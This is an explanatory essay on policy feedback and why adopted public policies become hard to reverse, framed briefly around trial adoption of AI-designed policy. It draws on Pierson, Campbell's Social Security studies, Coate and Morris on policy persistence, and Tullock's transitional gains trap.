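# Policy feedback and the difficulty of reversing adopted policies

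## What does it mean for an adopted policy to be reversible?

A public policy is reversible if people can end it after adopting it. In a democracy, almost every policy in force is reversible, since either the legislature that passed a law or the next one may repeal it. Yet legislatures often keep policies that one would expect them to repeal, and political scientists have spent several decades working out why. Much of their answer concerns policy feedback, the effect of an existing policy on later politics and so on the policy's own future. A pension or a subsidy gives people, firms and agencies something to lose, and they may then block its repeal.

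When nobody can judge a proposal in advance, a government may promise that citizens can try the policy now and withdraw it later if it turns out badly. This promise has an obvious use for AI-designed policy, meaning policy whose main content an AI system generated or chose, regardless of who adopts or administers it. A tax schedule or benefit formula from such a system might be too intricate for voters, or for most legislators, to evaluate beforehand. Provisional adoption, which puts a policy into force for a limited time or on condition of a later review, is a sensible substitute for understanding the policy only if a policy that turned out badly would really be withdrawn. The evidence on whether this happens comes from policies that people designed, mostly in the United States, so anything it implies about AI-designed policy is an inference.

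### Formal and practical reversibility

Formal reversibility is the legal power to end a policy by an ordinary decision or by letting it expire. Practical reversibility is a realistic chance that someone would end the policy if it proved worse than the alternative. "You can withdraw it later" could mean either, and a government can truthfully promise formal reversibility without being able to promise practical reversibility.

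Suppose a legislature votes to pay farmers for leaving a tenth of their land unploughed, in the hope of reducing floods downstream. A simple majority can repeal the law at any time. Six years later, the rivers flood as often as before, but forty thousand farmers count on the payment, they have an association with an office near the parliament, and three hundred inspectors have jobs measuring the unploughed land. The scheme costs each taxpayer only a few dollars. Most years someone introduces a repeal bill, and the agriculture committee, whose members come from farming districts, blocks it. Everyone has followed the rules, and the legal requirements for repeal are the same as on the first day, but repeal has become politically harder.

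American courts take some care to protect formal reversibility. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) describes the long-standing rule that one legislature cannot bind its successors, so it may not pass an unrepealable statute or one that requires a supermajority for its own repeal. The rule is weaker for contracts. The Supreme Court stated the rule in 1810, but in the same case it held Georgia to a land sale made by an earlier legislature. It has since enforced some bargains of this kind and not others. A government that signs long contracts with private firms can therefore leave its successors free to change the policy but required to compensate the firms if they do.

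The courts do very little about the kind of obstacle that protects the farm payment. The standard real example is Social Security, the federal old-age pension that Congress created in 1935. Congress could end it with an ordinary bill, though President Roosevelt boasted that "no damn politician" could ever scrap it. Levinson and Sachs also cite the legal scholar Ernest Young, who judged in 2007 that Social Security was less likely to disappear or change fundamentally over the next ten years than constitutional rights such as the right to an abortion. Social Security is still in place, while the abortion right outlasted Young's ten years but was ended by the Supreme Court in 2022 without a constitutional amendment.

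An old policy isn't necessarily irreversible, however. Laws against homicide are very old, but nobody calls them entrenched, because a majority would pass them again today. Levinson and Sachs allow that the same might be true of Social Security. If Americans want a public pension as much as they did in the 1930s, its survival shows only that the government is doing what voters ask. Practical reversibility concerns what would happen *if* a policy turned out worse than the alternative, and that has never happened with a policy that has always served people well. Counting surviving policies therefore can't measure practical reversibility, because the count includes policies that nobody wanted to remove as well as those that nobody could.

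### The ways a policy can end or shrink

The most direct way to reverse a policy is to repeal it. Congress passed a bankruptcy law in 1800 with a five-year term, and *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) recounts that Congress repealed it after three years amid widespread anger that it favoured merchants over farmers. Congress passed another in 1841, with no end date, and repealed it two years later. A law can also expire without a vote. The 1994 federal ban on certain assault weapons had a ten-year sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Some members proposed making the ban permanent, but Congress let it lapse.

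Defunding a policy takes away its money but leaves the statute in force. It works on programmes that need a new appropriation every year, but much less well on benefits that the law guarantees to everyone who qualifies, because the treasury can often keep paying them without an annual vote. An administration can also weaken a policy it dislikes by leaving posts empty, narrowing the eligibility rules, lengthening the application form or stopping inspections. These methods are quick, but the next administration can undo them almost as quickly, and in the meantime the policy's legal duties may still bind people who get little in return.

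A court can strike down a law or interpret it so narrowly that it has little effect. But courts decide whether a law is valid, not whether it works, so litigation cannot end a lawful policy that has merely failed. Replacement is the most ambiguous case, because a new policy may reverse the old one or only rename it, depending on how much of the old spending and how many of the old recipients it keeps. Legislators must also agree on the replacement, which can be much harder than agreeing that the current policy is bad.

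A citizen who accepted a policy on the promise that it was a trial would have reason to care which of these was available. Repeal, expiry or a thorough replacement would keep that promise, but leaving posts at the inspectorate unfilled for three years would not, even if the effect on the budget looked similar.

### Veto points and the default

A veto point is a stage of decision-making at which one body or group can stop a change. In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) calls the actors at these points veto players, meaning individuals or collective bodies who must agree to any change in the status quo. For a federal law in the United States, the veto players are the House, the Senate and the president, although two-thirds of both chambers can override the president. In practice, committees and the Senate rule requiring sixty votes to end debate on most bills add further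 veto points.

The outcome then depends on what counts as the status quo. In a federal version of the farm payment example, supporters hold the Senate, while opponents hold the House and the presidency. Either side needs all three to pass a law. If the existing law has no end date, the payments continue because the opponents can't repeal it. If it has a sunset clause, the payments stop when it expires because the supporters can't renew it, even though public opinion, the balance of power and the state of the rivers are the same in both cases.

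Gersen writes that permanent and temporary laws differ formally only in this default. Members of the First Congress had already debated it when considering whether the Impost Act, which taxed imports, should have an end date. Some thought a sunset clause unnecessary because a later Congress could always repeal the act. Elbridge Gerry replied that without one, the president or a single house could block the repeal. His opponents were relying on the act's formal reversibility, while Gerry doubted that it would be reversible in practice. James Madison's proposal to include the clause won.

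Alexander Hamilton defended the constitutional rule that Congress may fund an army for no more than two years at a time. He argued that expiry would force legislators to reconsider the funding and vote on it publicly, and would give the opposition a regular chance to raise the alarm. Gersen finds this plausible but far from certain. Legislators may pass a temporary law more easily than a permanent one, and may examine it less closely when it comes up for renewal. An end date also applies to good and bad policies alike, so anyone who holds a single veto point can end a policy that works.

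The default also affects how much a policy is worth to the people who gain from it. Suppose a law pays a benefit *v* every year, and a recipient values money next year at a fraction δ of money now. If the law is certain to last forever, it is worth *v*/(1 − δ). With δ at 0.95, that is twenty times the annual benefit, whereas a law certain to stop after five payments is worth about four and a half times the annual benefit. A group expecting five payments therefore has less reason to buy equipment or hire a lobbyist than a group expecting payments indefinitely. But the calculation holds only if recipients believe the end date, and as Gersen says, nobody in practice knows the chance of an extension or an early repeal. Recipients who are confident of renewal will behave as though the law were permanent.

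### What adoption changes

Veto points obstruct adoption as well as repeal. The farm scheme had to clear the same bodies to become law that a repeal would have to clear, so those bodies make repeal hard, but no harder than adoption was. A policy is entrenched when it becomes harder to reverse than it was to adopt, through legal rules or through the interests that have grown around it. Levinson and Sachs treat this as one of two common yardsticks, the other being whether some obstacle stops a present majority from getting its way. A constitution that needed supermajorities to pass and needs them for amendment may meet only the second, because it can frustrate a majority every year without having become any harder to change.

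These interests belong to the policy's constituency, which here means the people and organisations that gain from the policy and may act to defend it. Before the farm law passed, its future recipients were scattered, and many did not know they would qualify. Afterwards, they were on a payment register, and an association could write to them when a repeal bill appeared.

The farmers also had something to lose. People tend to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, which psychologists call loss aversion. This helps a policy's opponents before adoption and its supporters afterwards. Suppose the scheme pays farmers 100 million a year, costs taxpayers 120 million and does nothing about floods, and that everyone feels a loss twice as keenly as a gain. Before adoption, the farmers expect a gain of 100 million, while the taxpayers expect a loss that feels like 240 million. A few years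 later, repeal would give the taxpayers a gain of 120 million and the farmers a loss that feels like 200 million. The farmers' loss now feels larger than the taxpayers' gain, even though the scheme still wastes 20 million a year. On these figures, the law would have had a poor chance of passing if voters had known what it would do. It could pass if they expected it to prevent floods, or if someone assured them that it was only a trial.

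The numbers are invented, and they depend on both sides having come to treat the current arrangement as normal, which takes time and may not happen in a short trial. Levinson and Sachs would also not call the result entrenchment to the extent that it comes from a change in what people want. They take preferences as given, whatever their origin, and ask only what keeps a present majority from prevailing. That is reasonable for a theory of democratic legitimacy, but it is too lenient a standard for judging a trial. If receiving a payment makes people unwilling to give it up, the trial has altered the judgement it should have informed. But the recipients may instead have learned that the policy is good, and it is hard to tell from outside which has happened.

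Political difficulty of this sort differs from damage that no vote can undo. Levinson and Sachs borrow the example of a legislature that replaces a park's concrete paths with gravel to keep cyclists out. Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, describes how American housing and transport policy after the Second World War drew massive investment into suburbs, which then narrowed the choices open to later governments.

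### Where the idea came from

Scholars usually trace the study of policy feedback to *Politics, pressures and the tariff* (Schattschneider, 1935), a book about how Congress revised the American tariff in 1929 and 1930. In it, Schattschneider remarked that "new policies create a new politics". Until then, and for a long time afterwards, most political scientists treated policy as a product of politics and seldom as a cause of it.

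Campbell, in a review of the field, traces the idea from Schattschneider to Theodore Lowi, who in 1964 developed Schattschneider's remark into a typology. Lowi reasoned that government policies shape people's expectations, which in turn shape how they deal with one another in politics, so each type of policy should have its own type of politics. When a government hands out favours one at a time, as Congress did with the old tariff, the recipients have little reason to fight each other and the people who pay hardly notice. Regulation sets organised groups against one another. Redistribution between rich and poor mobilises the broad coalitions that parties depend on.

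Theda Skocpol's *Protecting Soldiers and Mothers* (1992), a history of early American social policy, traced this process over decades. It showed that much of the organised demand for better pensions among Union veterans of the Civil War came after Congress had first made the pensions more generous. Pierson, who built a general theory of feedback partly on Skocpol's work, complained that the field had plenty of persuasive cases but few propositions about how often such effects occur. He also pointed out that a new policy can mobilise its opponents, as when the business regulation of the early 1970s drove American companies from many industries into common organisations. Schattschneider's phrase allows for this, since the new politics can include opposition to the policy. More recently, Jacobs and Mettler's *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics* noted that feedback does not always occur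 and that its form varies considerably when it does.

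## How does a policy create its own defenders?

Pierson's 1993 framework distinguishes between a policy's effects on what people can do in politics and its effects on what they believe. Resource effects, the first kind, come from the money, services, time or organisation that a policy provides and the incentives that come with them. Interpretive effects come from what people learn from the policy about government, their own standing and their interests. Either kind can reach government elites (officials and politicians), interest groups or the mass public, which makes six routes from a policy to later politics. Researchers had mostly studied elites and interest groups, but Pierson suspected that effects on the public would matter most.

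### Six routes from a policy to later politics

Among officials, the main resource effect is on administrative capacity. When the Depression came, Sweden already ran public works programmes, and their staff and procedures helped the government create jobs. Britain had built unemployment insurance instead, so its offices were much better at extending benefits than at organising work. The interpretive effect is a kind of habit, which Hugh Heclo found when he studied social policy in the same two countries. Once officials had used social insurance against one risk to people's incomes, they tended to treat it as the natural answer to others.

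A policy can bring interest groups new members. In Sweden, the government gave unions authority over unemployment funds, so workers had a private reason to join. Bo Rothstein compared countries and found that union membership rose quickly and settled at a higher level where governments had chosen this design. Groups also draw lessons from policies, and those lessons can turn them against similar ones. The Civil War pensions had done much to organise veterans, but middle-class reform groups came to see the pensions as a scandalous example of party patronage. Their reaction held back federal social spending until the 1930s.

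For the public, resource effects include the commitments people make because a policy exists, such as retiring with few savings because they expect a public pension. Interpretive effects often depend on what people can see. Harold Wilensky argued that how visible a tax is may matter more politically than how high it is, since shoppers hardly notice a tax included in prices but do notice an income tax. Pierson cites Paul Kennedy's explanation of how eighteenth-century Britain could outspend France in war despite having a smaller population. Britain relied on duties that people barely saw, while French taxpayers faced many private collectors and internal tolls.

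Of these claims, Pierson thought those about how policies affect officials' resources were the least well established, partly because nobody had settled what makes a state administratively strong. He also doubted policy typologies such as Lowi's, because a single policy has many politically relevant features, whose effects depend on parties and institutions.

### From a benefit to a political response

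To create effective defenders, a policy must first give people a benefit that they notice and attribute to the policy. These recipients must then organise and act politically, and politicians must respond. The process can fail at any of these steps.

A policy fails to create defenders if its benefit is too small to change what people can do. *Policy Makes Mass Politics* (Campbell, 2012) gives the example of American cash welfare for poor families, which paid too little to raise recipients' political activity. Politicians prefer designs that deliver benefits early and costs late. If a policy's benefits take ten years to arrive, it may have no satisfied recipients when its opponents first try to repeal it.

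People may also receive a benefit without noticing it. The political scientist Douglas Arnold, on whom Pierson draws, calls this the condition of visibility. A single large payment to a compact group is easier to notice than small, irregular gains across a whole population. Many governments subsidise private activities through tax breaks, which seldom come up for an annual vote or make news. Few recipients may be grateful for such a policy, but it may survive without their support because its opponents don't notice it either. Visibility also carries risks. NASA chose a crewed space shuttle over uncrewed alternatives, and its supporters hoped that the attention given to each flight would build support for the space programme. The loss of the shuttle *Challenger* then badly damaged the agency's reputation.

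Attribution, which Arnold calls traceability, requires people to connect an outcome to a policy, and then connect the policy to someone they can reward or blame. A manufacturer can see that a tariff on foreign competitors raises its profits, while shoppers may dislike the higher prices but are unlikely to trace them to trade policy. Benefits that rise automatically with inflation weaken the second connection, since no politician has to vote for the increase. The American climate law of 2022, discussed in a later section, seems to have suffered because attribution failed.

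Recipients who understand what they stand to lose still have to find one another. Dairy farmers meet through their trade, and homeowners beside a toxic dump are neighbours. People on disability payments may lose just as much from a government decision, but they usually have no such network.

People with a strong motive to defend a policy may still not act. American welfare recipients depend on caseworkers whose decisions can seem arbitrary, and Joe Soss found that many come to distrust government in general as a result. Campbell reports that they take part in politics even less than their low incomes would predict. This interpretive effect works against the policy's survival, because the people with the most to lose have learned that complaining is useless.

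Finally, politicians may respond to recipients' complaints about a proposed cut by redesigning it so that fewer people notice, instead of dropping it. Kent Weaver called the general strategy blame avoidance. Recipients have an advantage at this stage because an ally at a single veto point can stop a repeal.

In the farm scheme from the previous section, suppose that 90 per cent of the forty thousand recipients notice the payment, and 60 per cent of those know which law it comes from. Half of these belong to the farmers' association, and a fifth of those members write to a legislator when a repeal bill appears. That produces 2,160 letters, from about one recipient in twenty. Few recipients write in this invented example, but two thousand letters to one agriculture committee may be enough to protect the payment if supporters of repeal send none.

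### Concentrated gains and diffuse costs

Taxpayers may well send no one to oppose the scheme. It pays out 100 million dollars a year, or 2,500 dollars to the average recipient, and costs forty million taxpayers 120 million, or three dollars each. A two-million-dollar campaign for repeal would be an excellent investment for taxpayers as a group, at five cents each. But just finding out that the scheme exists would take a taxpayer more than three dollars' worth of time.

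This reasoning comes from Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which argues that people don't automatically act on a shared interest, because those who do nothing get the same result as those who do the work. A farmer who skips the association's fee, for example, still keeps the payment if the association wins. Concentrated interests such as the farmers' therefore have to solve this problem too, though it is easier for them.

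Organisations often solve the free-rider problem with what Olson called selective incentives, benefits that only members receive. Policies can create opportunities to offer them. The AARP, the main American organisation for older people, sold health insurance to its members before Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, began in 1965. It later sold policies that covered what Medicare left out. Many people therefore had a reason to join besides lobbying, and Pierson notes that the resulting lobby had no equal in other countries. Sometimes the government plays a more direct part. Olson wrote that the American Farm Bureau, later a powerful defender of farm programmes, "was created by the government".

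Even a group as large as older Americans, who number in the tens of millions, can organise when each member has enough at stake and someone gives them a reason to join. How much each person has at stake matters more here than how many people share that stake. Pierson expected feedback to be strongest where few groups were already active, because new organisations are hard to start and people prefer to join one that already works. In the early 1960s, for instance, the federal government encouraged a network of state commissions on women's issues. This was a weak policy, but it paid for communication within a movement that had few organisations of its own, and it affected how the movement developed.

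### Older Americans and Social Security

Social Security illustrates many of these steps. In its early years, the programme paid modest pensions to a fraction of retired people, and older Americans were the least politically active age group. By the 1970s it covered nearly all older Americans and kept most of them out of poverty. Campbell's *How Social Security Encourages Older Americans to Be Active Citizens* reports that by the early 1980s they had overtaken younger people in voting, donating to campaigns and contacting officials. She attributes much of the change to the programme, which gave them income and free time, made their welfare visibly dependent on government, and gave parties and interest groups an obvious way to address them as a group.

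The timing alone is weak evidence, since older people also became healthier over these decades and Medicare began partway through. Campbell (2002), in *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens*, used a stronger test, based on income. In the United States, richer people take part in politics more than poorer people in almost every way researchers have measured. But the poor depend most on Social Security, which in 1992 supplied 82 per cent of the income of the poorest fifth of older people, 64 per cent for the middle fifth and 18 per cent for the richest fifth. If this dependence drives people to act, political activity about Social Security should fall as income rises, reversing the usual pattern.

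In a 1981 Roper survey, 81 per cent of people aged 65 and over said they closely followed news about Social Security, compared with 54 per cent of younger adults. No age group showed as much interest in any other topic on the list as older people did in Social Security. Among older people, interest in other domestic and foreign news rose with income, while interest in Social Security fell at higher incomes.

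The main test used the 1990 Citizen Participation Study, a survey that covered Social Security recipients' activity over the previous five years. Recipients with higher incomes were much less likely to have contacted an official to complain about Social Security payments. Voting with the programme in mind and donating to a campaign because of it rose with income at first and then fell. Campbell had expected this for donations, because the poorest recipients have little money to give. Data from the 1996 National Election Study suggested that parties reinforced the pattern. Among younger adults, parties were more likely to contact people with higher incomes. Among older people, they contacted those with moderate incomes most, and the poor about as often as the rich.

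The reversal is not easily explained by a stronger sense of civic duty among older people or by Social Security's popularity with everyone. But it is limited evidence for a large conclusion. The 1990 analysis rests on 235 older respondents, and complaints to officials were rare even among the poorest. The question about complaints would also count someone chasing a missing cheque rather than defending the programme. Roper asked about "legislation to deal with changes in Social Security" in 1981, when cuts were under discussion, so the 81 per cent may partly reflect alarm. Interest did last, however. In a 1998 exit poll, 31 per cent of older voters named Social Security as the issue that mattered most to their vote for the House, more than named any other issue.

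In 1981 the Reagan administration proposed cutting Social Security benefits for people who retired early and delaying cost-of-living increases. Older people sent Congress a surge of letters. Campbell writes that the proposals were soon dropped, and she treats the episode as a case of recipients defending their programme. It fits that pattern well because the threatened loss was large, immediate and easy to blame on the administration. The order of events doesn't show how much the letters contributed, because members of Congress could have foreseen the reaction without them.

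People have written to Congress about Social Security to seek gains as well as to prevent losses. *Bringing the Constituents Back In*, a history based on letters in congressional records, describes how the prospect of better benefits in the 1950s led many Americans to write for the first time. Scholars had usually credited that decade's expansion to planners inside the Social Security bureaucracy. The letters suggest that each round of amendments came partly from people who felt entitled to make claims on the government, and that each round also increased the number of people who felt this way.

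Suzanne Mettler's 2005 study of the GI Bill, which paid for the education of veterans after the Second World War, found that veterans who used the education benefit later took a larger part in politics and civic life, especially those who would otherwise have been unlikely to go to college. The resource effect was the education itself. The interpretive effect was a sense of reciprocity, since many veterans felt they owed something to the country that had given them the opportunity. As Campbell points out, self-interest can't be the only way policies change behaviour. But this greater participation did not necessarily give the GI Bill a constituency to defend it, and most of these veterans had already used the benefit.

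### Defenders who are not recipients

Some of a policy's strongest defenders may never receive the benefit it was meant to provide. Besides employing inspectors, the farm scheme might pay a company to photograph the fields from the air and give county governments a grant to keep the payment register. The early steps in the sequence are easy for these defenders. The company, for example, has the contract in its accounts, knows exactly which law pays for it, and probably already employs someone who talks to legislators.

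Agencies can be especially useful defenders of a policy while it is young. Martha Derthick's 1979 history of Social Security describes how its officials protected the programme during the Second World War, when it had many opponents and still few pensioners to defend it. They later lobbied presidents and Congress to expand it and to create Medicare. State governments can also defend programmes whose recipients have little influence. Medicaid, the joint federal and state health programme for people with low incomes, sends large sums of federal money through state budgets, so governors of either party have a reason to resist cuts.

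Private providers also gain influence when the government comes to depend on them. Pierson notes that a policy may work only if outside groups supply information or skilled staff that the government lacks. Those groups can then expect the government to listen to them, and they can turn their own preferences into policy. Their interest in the policy also differs from that of its intended recipients. For example, a company that photographs fields for a flood scheme needs the scheme to continue but doesn't need the floods to stop.

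### Increasing returns and path dependence

A policy can become hard to reverse even if nobody lobbies for it, because people have arranged their lives around it. Pierson took this part of his theory from economics. A process has increasing returns when each step in one direction makes continuing more attractive than switching. The economist Brian Arthur had listed four sources of increasing returns in technology: high set-up costs, skill that grows with use, the advantage of doing what others do, and people's efforts to pick the option they expect to win. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard. Typists and manufacturers had already settled on it when supposedly better layouts appeared, so it remained the standard, though economists have since disputed whether the rivals were better. Douglass North extended the idea from technology to institutions, and Pierson extended it to policies.

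Pierson's clearest example is the public pension. Since 1939, Social Security has paid each year's pensions from that year's contributions. Suppose workers contribute a tenth of their wages, and a government wants them to put that tenth into private accounts instead. Retired people would still need their pensions, and it would be too late for them to save. Until the old promises ran out, workers would have to pay a tenth for retirees and another tenth for themselves. A switch would have cost little in the scheme's first year, when almost nobody was owed a pension. A few decades later, the double payment is a serious obstacle even for someone who believes private accounts would have been better from the start. Pierson thought this helped explain why President Reagan could not restructure public pensions, while Margaret Thatcher, facing a less mature British scheme, could.

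Lock-in of this kind is often hard to study because politicians stop proposing an alternative once it has become too expensive, so there is no political fight to observe.

Pierson returned to the idea in a 2000 article on increasing returns and path dependence, the tendency of a course to become harder to leave the longer people have followed it. A simple model shows why early events matter. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball, and each ball drawn at random is returned with another of the same colour. The first draw is equally likely to be red or blue. If it is red, the chance of red on the next draw is two in three, and after a second red it is three in four. Once the urn holds a hundred balls, one more draw changes the proportion of red by less than one percentage point, so the proportion settles at a value nobody could have predicted at the start.

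If policies behave like this, the first few years after adoption, which a trial would cover, have an outsized influence on what follows. But the urn model probably exaggerates how firmly an early choice binds voters and legislators, because it leaves out their ability to notice a bad result and decide that switching is worth major disruption.

### The problem of inferring feedback from survival

Critics of early feedback research reasonably objected that it treated a programme's survival, which the theory was meant to explain, as evidence for the theory. Scholars would find a lasting programme supported by a lobby and conclude that the programme had survived because it had created the lobby. But policies can also last because they are popular, as laws against homicide do, and a popular programme would probably attract a lobby anyway.

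Pierson accepted much of this in 1993, warning that researchers could use the label "policy feedback" in place of an argument. He wanted them to look for the links between a policy and its political effects. One could start with an interest group, find out why its members keep paying, and check whether that incentive comes from a policy. One could also compare different ways of reaching the same goal. A government can support farm incomes by buying surplus crops, guaranteeing prices or sending farmers money, and if feedback is real, these methods should produce different farm lobbies. To test for lock-in, a researcher needs a comparable case where it did not happen.

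Comparisons across cases tend to support more modest claims about how policies create their own defenders. Edwin Amenta and colleagues studied how five American states came to adopt unemployment insurance. In Wisconsin, earlier work on such policies had left a network of experienced advocates, which plausibly helped the state act first. Across the five states, though, support among experts had little effect without strong backing in the legislature.

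The most convincing tests compare people who were assigned a benefit at random with people who were not. In 2008 Oregon had too few places in its Medicaid programme, so it allocated them by lottery, and winners and losers differed only by luck. Katherine Baicker and Amy Finkelstein found that Medicaid raised voter turnout by about 7 per cent in that November's presidential election. Because the places were assigned at random, the benefit itself must have caused the increase, but the effect soon faded.

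## Why can a harmful policy survive once it is in place?

American farm programmes began as help for impoverished farmers and continued long after many recipients had become richer than the taxpayers who supported them. Coate and Morris (1995), in *Policy Persistence*, call the usual explanation, that people who gain from a policy organise to defend it, seriously incomplete. If farmers can organise well enough to keep a subsidy, they could presumably have organised well enough to win it, and would have it today whether or not an earlier government had adopted it. To argue that a policy survives because it was once adopted, one has to show how adoption changed someone's incentives.

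Loss aversion is one possible explanation, and Coate and Morris find it plausible in some cases. But they object that it is hard to say in general what people regard as the status quo, which makes it hard to predict which policies will last. Economists have also proposed explanations in which a bad policy survives even though everyone calculates correctly.

### Firms that adapt to a policy

Coate and Morris's model has two periods and one firm, which can work in either of two sectors but must pay to move between them. A policy such as a tariff makes one sector profitable enough to justify the move, but it costs the public more than it gives the firm. In the second period, a politician who cares about both the country's total wealth and personal consumption decides whether the policy continues. The firm can therefore offer a political contribution in return for the policy, while the public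 is too scattered to make a counter-offer.

Suppose a tariff costs the public 10 million dollars a year. It raises a firm's annual profit by 4 million, or by 9 million if the firm first spends 20 million to convert its factory. Politicians count each dollar of the firm's gain as 1.50 dollars. Before the conversion, they would weigh 6 million against 10 million and end the tariff. Afterwards, they would weigh 13.5 million against 10 million and keep it, although the country loses 1 million a year.

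In the original model, this extra weight comes from lobbying. Suppose the politician would sacrifice half a dollar of national wealth for a dollar of personal consumption. Before the conversion, the tariff reduces national wealth by 6 million a year, so the politician wants 12 million to keep it, but the firm would pay at most 4 million. After the firm invests in the conversion, the national loss is only 1 million, so the politician wants only 2 million, and the firm would pay up to 9 million.

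Adoption makes a difference only if politicians are moderately biased towards the firm. In this example, if they weigh its gain at less than about 1.1, they end the tariff whatever the firm has spent. If they weigh it at more than 2.5, the firm gets its tariff even without converting, so earlier adoption doesn't explain the tariff. Coate and Morris derive a similar range for their general model.

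Once the firm has converted, the country has less reason to repeal the tariff. The 20 million spent on the conversion cannot be recovered, and repeal would now save only 1 million a year instead of 6 million. But over ten years the tariff and the conversion together cost the country 30 million, all of which it could have avoided by never adopting the tariff.

### How long people expect a policy to last

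The conversion adds 5 million a year to the firm's profit, so the firm recovers the 20 million in four years, ignoring interest. Converting is worthwhile only if the firm expects the tariff to last longer than that.

Suppose the tariff has a three-year sunset clause. A firm that expects the tariff to end on schedule would spend 20 million converting its factory to gain 15 million, so it doesn't convert. Three years later, politicians weigh the firm's gain of 6 million from renewal against the public's loss of 10 million and let the tariff lapse. A firm that expects one renewal would gain 30 million over six years, so it converts. Its gain from renewal then outweighs the public's loss, and politicians renew the tariff. Whether the clause ends the tariff therefore depends on whether the firm expected it to.

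A single large firm may not need to guess, because it can work out that its own conversion will secure the renewal. Thousands of small firms would each have to predict what the others will do. *Resistance to Reform*, a 2004 comment by Ciccone, describes this circularity among workers deciding whether to change trades. If they expect a reform to last, more of them move into the trade it favours and then vote to keep it.

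A credible end date can therefore prevent a constituency from forming, but it also discourages investment that a good policy may need. Coate and Morris cite Dani Rodrik's argument that a reform is more likely to last if private investors respond to it strongly at the start.

Voters may also oppose a policy with temporary benefits because they doubt it will end when those benefits do. Suppose the tariff costs the public 10 million a year but would bring it a benefit worth 15 million in the first year only, by keeping a factory open during a shortage. A one-year tariff would leave the public 5 million better off, and the firm would gain as well. But if voters expect the tariff to last ten years, they expect to pay 100 million for a benefit of 15 million, so they sensibly oppose it. In *Policy persistence*, Coate and Morris (1999) present this as a political failure.

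The mechanism can also make a temporary suspension permanent. Coate and Morris consider a lender such as the World Bank, which offers a country a loan on condition that it drops a wasteful tariff for one period. Without the tariff, the firm it protected moves to another sector. When the condition lapses, the tariff is worth less to the firm, which may not pay enough to get it back. The political scientist Robert Bates was more pessimistic about such loans. He expected that once prosperity returned, powerful groups in Africa would again find politicians willing to intervene in markets for them. Coate and Morris give a reason why he might be wrong, but they offer no data to support it.

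Several changes to the assumptions would overturn their result. If adapting cost nothing, past policy would not affect later policy. If the public could organise, it could outbid the firm. Voters who had seen the first period might elect a politician who was harder to influence with money. With several firms, free-riding might prevent the lobbying needed to keep the policy.

Compensating the converted firm does not reliably end the tariff. Replacing the tariff with 9 million a year in cash would save the public money, as long as collecting the tax wasted less than 1 million. But Coate and Morris show that if politicians care only about total wealth and their own consumption, the firm may collect the cash and keep the tariff too. The cash replaces the tariff only if cash is the cheaper way to benefit the firm and politicians also face a limit on how much they can charge the public.

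The model implies that policies should last longer where people have sunk more money into them, but Coate and Morris do not test this. The best evidence that adoption matters comes from Zach Freitas-Groff's study of more than 800 American state policies that went to close referendums. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), passing a referendum raises the chance that the policy is in force decades later. This shows that adoption has lasting effects, but not that investment causes them.

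### Privileges that people have paid for

The firm in Coate and Morris's model still profits from its tariff. The economist Gordon Tullock, in his 1975 article "The Transitional Gains Trap", described policies that are very hard to repeal even though they may no longer give anyone an unusual profit. His main example was the taxi medallion, a licence that some American cities require for each cab and issue in limited numbers.

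Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the limit on taxis lets the holder of a medallion earn an extra 10,000 dollars a year. If similar investments pay 5 per cent, buyers will bid the price of a medallion up to 200,000 dollars, since 5 per cent of 200,000 is 10,000. Someone who received the medallion free from the city can sell it and keep the 200,000, while the buyer earns only the same return as on similar investments. Yet if the city abolished the limit, the present holder would lose the whole 200,000. Law & Liberty's *The Transitional Gains Trap* points out that many of these owners never lobbied for the system.

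Tullock (1986), in *Transitional Gains and Transfers*, extended the argument to benefits that nobody can sell. The first students at South Carolina's state university gained from a degree that few others had. As more people enrolled, the advantage shrank until, in Tullock's view, a marginal student did no better by studying than by going straight to work. Closing the university would still hurt its current students. Tullock offered this mostly as conjecture, but the example illustrates how competition for a benefit can use up its value even when it has no market price.

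In *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, Kay (2004) thinks that governments can abandon most bad economic policies but usually can't reverse the damage done by restrictive licensing. The rules often begin with good reasons. Passengers get into strangers' cars in places they don't know, so it makes sense to keep out criminals and control fares. But once a city regulates taxis, it comes under pressure to regulate more, and a limit on the number of taxis turns permission to drive one into an asset.

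If buyers see a one-in-ten chance each year that the city will abolish the limit before they collect that year's income, they will pay only 60,000 dollars for a medallion. If they are certain that the limit will end after ten years, the medallion is worth about 77,000 dollars at the start and loses value each year until it is worth nothing. The last owner loses nothing when the limit ends, because they paid only for the years of income they received.

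That removes the owner's best argument against expiry, but the owner still has an interest in preventing it. On the final day, making the medallion permanent would be worth 200,000 dollars to its owner. And buyers who expect the city to give in will again have a large investment to lose if the city lets the medallion expire as planned.

Compensation should provide a way out. Suppose the limit costs passengers 12,000 dollars a year for every medallion. The city could borrow 200,000, buy out the owner and pay the 10,000 in annual interest from a tax on fares. Passengers would be 2,000 a year better off, and the owner would be no worse off. If such bargains are available, it is odd that cities don't make them, and the blog post *No transitional gains traps?* (2012) agrees with the economist Donald Wittman that the trap is a bit of a puzzle. Offsetting Behaviour's *Liquor traps* (2013), which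 applies Tullock's argument to alcohol permits, suggests that the trap persists because voters often don't understand hidden transfers and regularly oppose changes that would help them. A buyout also replaces a cost that passengers hardly notice with a large, very public payment to taxi owners.

Politicians may have their own reasons to leave the privilege in place. Holcombe (2019), in *Transitional gains and rent extraction*, links Tullock's trap to the way politicians extract payments from people who hold government privileges. McKenzie (2017) notes that such payments can also weaken the defence of a policy, because they leave its beneficiaries with less to protect. If medallion owners had to give politicians $4,000 of their extra $10,000 a year, a medallion would sell for $120,000 rather than $200,000.

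McKenzie wrote about a proposal to cap the federal tax deduction for state and local taxes at $10,000. He thought Tullock's trap made such reforms very difficult but not impossible, and Congress enacted the cap that year.

Taxi owners have also lost much of their money without any repeal. According to the Troy Messenger column *The unintended consequences of Uber*, New York medallions reached 1.2 million dollars before companies such as Uber began offering rides without them. Prices then fell by more than a quarter in many cities. Philadelphia hoped to sell new permits for nearly 500,000 dollars each but got 80,000. The fall fits Tullock's claim that the price of a medallion reflected the value of restricted competition. It also suggests that the owners' political strength depended on the city's ability to keep competitors out. When new technology let competitors in, owners had to win new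 restrictions instead of merely blocking a repeal.

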